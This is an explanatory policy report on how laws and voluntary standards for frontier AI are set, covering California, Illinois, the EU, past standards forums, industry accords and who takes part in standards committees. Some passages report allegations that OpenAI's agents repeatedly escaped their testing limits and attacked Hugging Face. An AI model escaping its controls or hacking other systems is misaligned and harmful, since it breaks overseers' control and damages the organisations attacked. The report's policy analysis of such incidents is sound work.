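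OpenAI has itself asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

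Whistleblower protection doesn't need a technical standard either, but its strength depends on whom the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility. A political decision caused that weakness, so agreement on technical tests wouldn't fix it.

#### The lawsuit against OpenAI

SB 53 gives California no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's first big case against a frontier developer did follow a public scandal.

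On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls, then missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped.

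Bonta's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on general law. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

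The case shows that a state can sue without waiting for an agreed standard. A court may still have to decide which safeguards would have been sufficient, and the October practices didn't exist when the attack happened in July. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI wanted to advance "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". If the court sets out what OpenAI should have done, other developers will probably treat its judgment as a partial standard.

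### What Illinois's auditors will measure against

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and send the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A redacted summary will be public. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

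The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes these as audits of whether the developer complies with its safety framework. So the auditor will measure a company mainly against its own promises, as the annual auditor in the proposed FRONTIER Act would.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run three specific tests for biological weapons risk before every release, and another promises "appropriate testing". The first developer runs two of the three tests and fails that part of its audit. The second runs one quick test, calls it appropriate and passes because it has broken no clear promise, even though its model may be more dangerous. Annual audits could therefore encourage companies to make their frameworks vaguer.

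Illinois limits this problem somewhat by requiring a framework to address catastrophic-risk thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and several other subjects, so a company can't leave out an awkward one. The state also prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk. But neither rule gives an auditor a standard for how demanding a threshold should be. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the bill. It is easier for a company to endorse a bill that lets it write the criteria for its own audit.

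An auditor also needs rules for the audit itself, such as how many test records to inspect and what evidence to accept. Existing documents are more useful here. California's new registration law requires AI auditors to file a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO, NIST and national auditing bodies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Such standards can make two audits similarly thorough even if the audited companies made very different promises.

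California had considered audits before Illinois did. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a July 2025 version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give a young industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that audits could return under the next governor.

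Demand for standards has grown along with these laws. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. California state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the state's law on verification organisations, urged countries and AI companies to set up standards committees. They have a little over a year before Illinois's first audits are due.

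### Which duties had to wait

This table shows which of the main duties in the three jurisdictions need a technical standard. Pass-or-fail requirements need one, but disclosure duties don't.

| Duty | Where | Does it need a technical standard? | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment before sale | EU, high-risk systems | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Telling workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace | EU, high-risk systems | No | Postponed to the same dates |
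| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | EU, general-purpose models | Not for the process, but yes for a common limit | August 2025 |
| Publishing a safety framework | California, Illinois | No | January 2026 in California, January 2028 in Illinois |
| Reporting serious incidents | California, Illinois | No, but it needs clear definitions | January 2026 in California, January 2028 in Illinois |
| Protecting whistleblowers | California, Illinois | No | January 2026 in California, 2027 or 2028 in Illinois |
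| Yearly audit against the company's own framework | Illinois | No, unless the auditor must judge the framework | January 2028 |
| Avoiding false statements about catastrophic risk | Illinois | No | January 2027 |

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois whistleblower duties start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027, while the National Law Review gives 2028.

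The most important duty the EU postponed depends on a standard, and the EU gave that as its reason for the delay. California's duties, which don't depend on one, began on time. This fits the weak version of the standards-first argument, which would delay technical requirements but not disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

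Missing standards don't explain every delay. The EU postponed duties by the type of system they covered, so it delayed some that needed no standard. One was employers' duty to tell staff about hiring software, which doesn't depend on knowing how accurate the software should be. Legislators could have kept that duty on schedule and postponed only the conformity assessment. In Illinois, companies don't have to publish frameworks or report incidents until 2028, and missing standards can't explain that wait because companies already do both in California.

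Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California, New York and Illinois have effectively created a national compliance standard, because the largest developers operate in all three. But that standard mostly requires disclosure, so a weak framework can satisfy it.

### Did the European law come too early?

Someone who thinks legislators should have waited for the standards can point out that companies spent two years preparing for requirements without knowing the details. The deadline also led CEN and CENELEC to shorten the procedure that makes a consensus standard trustworthy, and they still didn't finish in time. If legislators had waited, they could have set the date once and kept it. The Commission moved towards this view when it proposed linking the duties to the standards' availability.

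On the opposite reading, the standards would not exist without the law. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, about six weeks after the Commission proposed the Act, and the committee has been working to the Commission's request since 2023. The Code of Practice also exists because the Act called for it.

This second reading goes a little too far, because some standards would probably have appeared anyway. An earlier CEN and CENELEC group had already recommended a committee on AI, and ISO and IEC published their standards on AI management and risk without a European legal deadline. But a committee choosing its own subjects would have had less reason to write standards for fundamental rights, a task JTC 21 found difficult because nobody had done it before.

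The causes of the delay don't clearly support either side. A large committee, limited money and slow agreement would also slow down an open forum with no law behind it. But the law added requirements that had no international model, and it allowed less than two years to write standards on ten subjects. Lawmakers could have kept the law and avoided much of the trouble by setting a longer timetable from the start, with an earlier date for the duties that needed no standard.

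Under either reading, JTC 21's pace suggests that standards for frontier AI could also take years. EN 18286 was adopted about five years after the committee was founded, and it is a quality management standard, which is much easier to write than a limit on dangerous capabilities. At that speed, a committee founded in January 2027 would finish its first standard in early 2032. Developers would release many generations of models before then, and a legislature that waited for the standard would have no binding duties in place for any of them.

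## What voluntary standard-setting has achieved without a law behind it

JTC 21 was slow even with a law and a deadline behind it. A forum that started without either would need to give participants another reason to agree. Four earlier cases suggest when such reasons are enough: a cybersecurity framework, a set of privacy talks, a web standard and a code for steam boilers. The several rounds of voluntary promises that AI companies have made since 2023 provide more direct evidence.

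### A cybersecurity framework in twelve months

In 2012, the US Senate twice failed to advance a bill on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, from cyberattacks. The US Chamber of Commerce had opposed it. On 12 February 2013, President Obama instead ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework with industry within a year.

NIST asked for written comments, held five workshops around the country and published a preliminary version of its Cybersecurity Framework in October 2013. More than 3,000 people took part. The final version came out on schedule on 12 February 2014. NIST paid for the process out of its federal budget and wrote the text itself, so it never needed a formal vote.

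The framework sorts security work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. It lists desired outcomes under each function, such as controlling who can log in remotely, with references to existing standards. A company describes what it does now, sets its own target and works on the difference, so there is no fixed standard for it to fail.

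This made agreement much easier, as did NIST's willingness to cut the most disputed part, a detailed appendix on privacy in the preliminary version. After companies objected, NIST replaced it with a shorter, more general passage that was closer to what industry had proposed.

The process involved some legal pressure. Obama's order also directed regulators to check whether their existing cybersecurity rules were sufficient and to propose action if they weren't, so companies had some reason to make the voluntary route work.

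Many companies adopted the framework, but its effect on security is unclear. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most agencies overseeing critical infrastructure had no way to measure how widely companies used it. Congress wrote NIST's role into law in December 2014 but kept the framework voluntary for companies. In 2017, President Trump made it compulsory for federal agencies.

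### The privacy talks that consumer groups left

In February 2012, the Obama administration tried something similar for privacy. It published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" and asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to bring companies and consumer groups together to write codes of conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could then take action against any company that publicly adopted a code and broke it.

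The first talks took a year and produced a draft code on short privacy notices for mobile apps, which few companies adopted. Talks on facial recognition began in February 2014, but nine consumer and civil liberties advocates, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, walked out together in June 2015.

They wanted companies to get people's permission before using facial recognition to identify them. To find common ground, they tried an extreme case, in which a company someone has never heard of identifies that person by name as they walk down a public street. The industry representatives wouldn't agree to require permission even then.

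Neither side had much reason to compromise. Companies would face no new federal rule if the talks failed. Advocates who compromised would have been endorsing a weaker standard than the laws in Illinois and Texas, which already required consent.

The remaining participants finished their recommendations in June 2016, encouraging companies to tell people about facial recognition but not generally calling for consent. Because most of the leading consumer groups had left, the document also had a weak claim to balance, one of OMB's five attributes. No federal law followed. The Illinois law had much more effect because it let individuals sue. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case, and a court approved the settlement in 2021.

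### Do Not Track

Mueller and Yoo present the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) as a success of voluntary standard-setting. It did succeed with web pages, but its attempt to standardise "Do Not Track" failed. Under Do Not Track, a browser would send each website a short signal that the user didn't want to be tracked. The signal was easy to write, but the W3C group, which first met in September 2011, also had to decide what a website should do when it received one.

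The FTC had called for a system like this in December 2010, and advertisers had reason to fear a law. In February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main self-regulatory group, promised at a White House event to honour a browser signal. Three months later, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default didn't express a user's choice, and that they didn't have to honour it.

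The objection had some merit, but the default also threatened far more revenue than a setting that few people would find. The group spent the next year arguing about what counted as tracking and which uses of data could continue. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped develop the signal, left in July 2013, and the Digital Advertising Alliance left in September.

The group continued for more than five years without them. It closed in January 2019, saying that too few browsers and websites had adopted its work to justify going further.

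California had meanwhile passed a law that required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a website could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal. Regulations that took effect in 2020 under the state's later privacy law require businesses to treat certain browser signals as a valid request not to sell the user's data. Browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched a new signal, Global Privacy Control, the same year. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the new signal.

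The new signal is technically very similar to the old one, but it mainly concerns selling and sharing data rather than all tracking. For a business in California, the biggest difference is that ignoring the new signal can be expensive.

### The boiler code

Massachusetts regulated boilers by law before the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote its boiler code, which is often cited as an example of engineers making an industry safer through a private standard. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Another shoe factory in the state exploded the following year. In 1907, the legislature created a Board of Boiler Rules, with seats for boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers.

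Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911. Manufacturers who sold boilers across the country could now face different requirements in every state. ASME appointed a committee that year to write a uniform code, which drew on the Massachusetts and Ohio rules. The first edition is dated 1914 and came out in 1915. States and cities then wrote the code into their laws, and in 1919 their inspectors founded a national board to apply it consistently.

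Private boiler standards existed before the law. Insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, and in 1884 ASME issued a voluntary code for testing boiler performance. Buyers and sellers both benefited from a common way of measuring efficiency, so nobody had to force them to agree. A national code for how strong a boiler must be took another 30 years and came only after states had begun to legislate.

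### When participants had a reason to agree

| | Cybersecurity Framework | Facial-recognition talks | Do Not Track | Boiler code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convened by | NIST, on the president's orders | NTIA | W3C | ASME |
| Main funding | Federal government | Federal government | W3C members' fees and participants' employers | ASME and its volunteers |
| Time taken | 12 months (2013–14) | 28 months (2014–16) | Over seven years (2011–19) | Over three years (1911–15) |
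| Who left | No major group | Nine consumer and civil liberties advocates | A leading privacy researcher and the main advertising alliance | No major group |
| What participants adopted | A framework with no minimum | Recommendations without a general consent rule | A signal that few websites honoured | Detailed construction rules |
| Law | Compulsory for federal agencies from 2017 | No federal law; Illinois and Texas already required consent | California required disclosure from 2014, and compliance with similar signals from 2020 | Massachusetts legislated first, in 1907; other laws later cited the code |

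Four well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but the differences between them make sense. NIST got agreement quickly on a document that did not require anyone to change. The two privacy forums broke down over requirements that would have cost companies revenue. ASME produced the only demanding standard of the four, and its members expected state laws whether or not they agreed on a standard.

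Do Not Track also shows the risk of relying on the threat of a law, as Mueller and Yoo suggest. The threat brought advertisers into negotiations in 2011 and 2012, but Congress then passed nothing, and the advertisers no longer had that reason to stay.

A shared format for frontier test reports resembles ASME's 1884 code, because developers and their customers would both find it useful. A limit that could delay a profitable model is more like Do Not Track. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois might push developers towards a common standard, as conflicting boiler rules did for boiler makers, but the pressure is weaker because the AI laws mostly require disclosure. A boiler maker in 1911 might have had to build a different boiler for each state, whereas an AI developer can often send each state a similar document.

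Boiler engineers could also calculate how much pressure a steel plate would withstand and add a safety margin, an advantage no law could have given them. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

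The deadline had some effect. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the ten days before the summit. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

In December 2025, METR compared 12 frameworks, all from the 20 companies that had signed by then, so 60% of the signatories had kept the easiest part of the promise. Only eight of the frameworks contained conditions for halting development, so on a strict reading at most 40% of the signatories had put the hardest part into a policy.

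This slightly overstates the failure, because some signatories weren't building the most capable models. Inflection AI, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Having a framework also doesn't prove that a company follows it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Google said it was keeping them, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

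In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Parmy Olson writes that the summit ended with a vague statement, which 60 countries signed and the United States and Britain refused to sign. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told her that the summit should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems and share the results.

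An earlier set of promises has a similar record. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so these scores probably understate what they do, but outsiders still can't tell whether most of them kept that promise.

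### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises of any developer, which was to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

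Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The argument is reasonable, and any voluntary standard faces the same incentive problem. The old promise was supposed to matter most when keeping it would make Anthropic lose its position in the race, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition grew.

The company announced the change openly and replaced the promise with public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. But another developer can't base its plans on a promise that its rival may cancel, so the promise could never have supported an agreement between them.

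California's SB 53 was already in force and wouldn't have prevented the change. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework but lets the developer rewrite it, provided the new version and the reasons for it are published within 30 days.

OpenAI's pause later in 2026 is some evidence that a company can pause voluntarily despite competition. But OpenAI paused only after its own agents had repeatedly escaped their limits, and it decided for itself when to resume.

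### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
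2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This is a sensible structure, similar to how large companies check their accounts. But financial auditors apply accounting standards, and the accord has no equivalent. It neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could duplicate SAFA's work.

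Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new offence, no fine and no power to block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but sets no date or condition.

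The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting, as did Amazon's founder, but none of them signed the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord has become more specific since September. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they set. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

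Four months from signature to minimum standards would be very fast. But the White House describes these as internal standards, so each company may still write its own minimum, and the six auditors could be checking against six different standards.

The companies also take a legal risk by meeting to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law.

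#### Could the FTC enforce it?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord. It argues that the FTC could punish companies that break their commitments, because they made them publicly. It adds that each company could choose its auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that the audits would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. The Obama administration also relied on the idea that the FTC could enforce public promises when it set up the NTIA talks.

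The idea has a sound legal basis. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often used that ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies. If a signatory told the public that an independent auditor had approved its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a strong case.

Most of the accord is harder to enforce. To show that a company had broken its promise of "robust" controls, the FTC would have to define robust controls, which a standard should already do. A company that only "aims" to hold a board meeting has promised even less. The FTC also can't do much about a promise that a company openly withdraws before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

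Penalties can take years too. In a first deception case, the FTC usually gets an order that forbids the company to repeat the conduct, and it can seek large fines only if the company violates that order. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook's $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order came in 2019.

Cato also has doubts about the accord. It would not bind a new laboratory that never signed it, unless courts came to treat it as the industry's standard of care. Smaller companies had no part in writing rules that might eventually apply to them. The accord also does not specify whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or who decides whether controls are robust. Cato worries that this vagueness leaves the government free to punish companies with little justification, and mentions the export controls the government used against Anthropic's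 Mythos and Fable models. A precise standard would therefore protect companies as well as the public.

The FTC's willingness to act is also uncertain. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the administration's "Super Intelligence Force", according to Crowell & Moring. He might know the companies' promises unusually well, but he would be enforcing an agreement that the president has presented as an alternative to regulation.

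### The Paris call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives, researchers and others, mostly by video. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security, which is separate from the statement from the 2025 summit.

The call comes closer than the accord to a plan for common standards. Governments, developers and researchers promised to set up a shared framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build ways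 to shut the models down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm.

The repository could be useful even if the rest failed. If several developers published results in the same format, outsiders could see where their tests differed, and a standards committee could use the results as a starting point. Like the 1884 boiler code, the repository requires agreement on how to report a measurement rather than on what result is acceptable.

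The call's greatest weakness is its list of signatories. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris call and the White House accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, which promises controls but no shared evaluation framework. Microsoft signed only the call. No Chinese developer signed either.

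Governments are divided as well. The British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* doesn't list their countries among the signatories. The list of participants included no EU officials, even though the EU has the most detailed binding rules for these models. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Countries that do so could still share test results, but they would be less likely to agree on a single standard.

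Libnanews also reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Britain wants to raise the subject at the G20, a group of major economies, when it holds the group's presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover many more developers. But it would need the consent of both governments, which have so far declined to sign a much looser text.

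### How much models could change during the process

The timetable matters because the models that a standard covers change while people negotiate it. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold during a one-year process and 512-fold during a three-year process.

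If the best model when a committee first met could do tasks that take a person one hour, the best model a year later could do eight-hour tasks. After three years, the best model could do 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of work.

The trend may not hold. METR's average for 2019 to 2025 was closer to seven months per doubling, and small differences in the rate compound quickly.

| Doubling time | Growth over a one-year process | Growth over a three-year process |
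|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | About 3 times | About 35 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times |

Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the length of task a model can complete. A model that can work for 500 hours on ordinary software isn't 500 times more useful to someone making a weapon than one that can work for an hour. Evaluators already struggle to measure the longest tasks, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The calculation mainly suggests that a committee's first draft may describe models that nobody uses any more.

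Rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can do is a problem for both slow forums and fixed rules. Suppose the best model can do ten-hour tasks, and a committee starts work on safeguards for models that can do 40-hour tasks. If task length doubles every four months, models would reach 40 hours in eight months, and a forum as fast as NIST's would finish four months too late. A legislature could put the 40-hour threshold into law immediately, but within a few years the law might cover nearly every new model, including cheap ones that no longer worried anybody.

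A forum or regulator could avoid some of this by publishing a rough first version and revising it several times a year. None of the four historical forums worked like that. Even NIST, which wrote its Cybersecurity Framework in one year, took more than four years to publish the first revision and almost six more to publish the second.

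## Who takes part in standard-setting, and what public money changes

A forum that revised its standard several times a year would keep up better with new models, but taking part would be more expensive because every revision means another draft to read and more meetings to attend. A large AI developer can assign several people to that work, while a consumer group may have one person covering AI and several other subjects.

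### How an open committee ends up with few authors

In principle, anyone with an interest can join JTC 21, the European committee writing the AI Act's standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) uses interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards to describe how participation works in practice. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it isn't a neutral source, but its account of the procedure is detailed.

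Suppose a charity that works on discrimination wants to influence the standard on risk management:

1. It joins its national standards body and pays the membership fee.
2. It asks for a place on the "mirror committee", which decides the country's position.
3. It sends an expert to JTC 21's working groups, where people argue over the wording.
4. It pays for the expert's time, travel and hotels until the standard is finished. The average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.
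5. It tries to win over the mirror committee, because the national bodies vote on the draft.

An expert from one non-profit told the Observatory that getting access to the documents alone took nine months.

A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies. Participants in standards meetings give only their name and country, so one company's position can look like international agreement. One anonymous expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points, and later realised that they all had the same line manager. A former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC described similar cases.

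An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Drafting often starts with a blank page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. A committee on frontier AI would probably start from the developers' own safety frameworks, because almost no one else has written anything as specific.

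### Who sits on the committees

To find out who belonged to JTC 21, the Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved or whom others clearly described as involved. It added a few names from other websites, such as conference profiles, for a total of 143.

| Type of organisation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
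| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the JTC 21 members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified from online mentions of the committee. But the sample is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the membership as more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives it as over 300. The Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems too confident, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can attract clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21.

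JTC 21's own questionnaire, launched in March 2025, suggests that industry is not the majority. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, although in January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have classified people differently. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, the Observatory's figures would be 38% for corporations and 62% for everyone else. Outsiders can't check this, because the results are on an internal platform.

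The figures for national committees are more reliable, since a few national bodies publish their membership lists. They also matter more, because these bodies vote. Industry held more than half the seats on the French AI committee, and civil society held 4%. Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

Organizations other than companies hold some of the influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness. But Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A delegation head has to present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence it beforehand.

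The public still can't see the membership list or the minutes. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman treats this as an unresolved problem and asks whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and the Commission says releasing their preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. That is a weak reason for hiding who employs the experts, because an attendance list is no substitute for the standard that customers pay for.

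### The capture argument and the reply

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape rules to serve themselves. Large AI developers could do this by writing a standard so weak that it changes nothing, or one so expensive that smaller rivals can't meet it.

The second route works because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a standard requires every developer, regardless of size, to spend $5 million a year on documentation, audits and security staff. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue, while one with $20 million would spend 25%. A volunteer project that releases open models couldn't pay.

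The European evidence fits the first route better. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the Observatory that many participants prefer best-practice standards to ones with enforceable requirements. Another expert said that lobbying by technology companies often limited international standards to recommendations, because requirements cost industry a lot of money.

The cost argument is also weaker for some frontier laws than for AI regulation in general. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the volunteer project is exempt from them. But small firms could still face the costs indirectly if a hospital or bank refused to buy from any supplier without a certificate.

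The usual reply is that a committee without the main developers would write standards nobody could apply. The Commission made a version of this argument to the Ombudsman. The Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with expertise the committee needs.

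This reply is even stronger for frontier AI, because a committee that hasn't seen the developers' records of failed tests might require a test that doesn't work or miss a danger that every laboratory knows about.

But the reply only shows that developers should take part. They could submit evidence and criticise drafts without writing the text or holding most of the votes. Without losing any expertise, a forum could also give each corporate group one vote, however many countries it operates in, and require consultants to name their clients.

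### What existing public money pays for

EU Regulation 1025/2012 recognises four kinds of interest that standards bodies tend to neglect, and the EU funds one organisation for each. These organisations can take part in the European committees but can't vote. The funding amounts are yearly averages and cover all their work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grant per year | What it does in JTC 21 |
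|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads a main working group |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year. According to the Commission, EU money covers most of what these organisations spend on standards. They still struggle with long processes and with international committees that don't automatically admit them. The size of a grant is a poor guide to influence on a particular standard. ETUC has the smallest grant but a prominent role in AI standards, while ECOS gets more than twice as much and does little on them.

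The EU also supports individual experts through StandICT.eu, a fellowship programme run by the Italian company Trust-IT with Dublin City University and other partners. Fellowships can quickly bring in a specialist for one piece of work, but an organisation with a permanent grant is better placed to follow a standard from the first draft to the vote.

American public money goes mainly to the government's own experts. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Britain gave its equivalent an initial £100 million in 2023. These budgets pay for testing and research that a standard would need, but not for consumer groups to take part in standards committees.

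NIST makes it easier to take part by holding workshops, which take a few days rather than six years. That helps explain why more than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society took part in its workshop on AI incidents. NIST summarised their views in Internal Report 8621, but it decides what to do with the comments.

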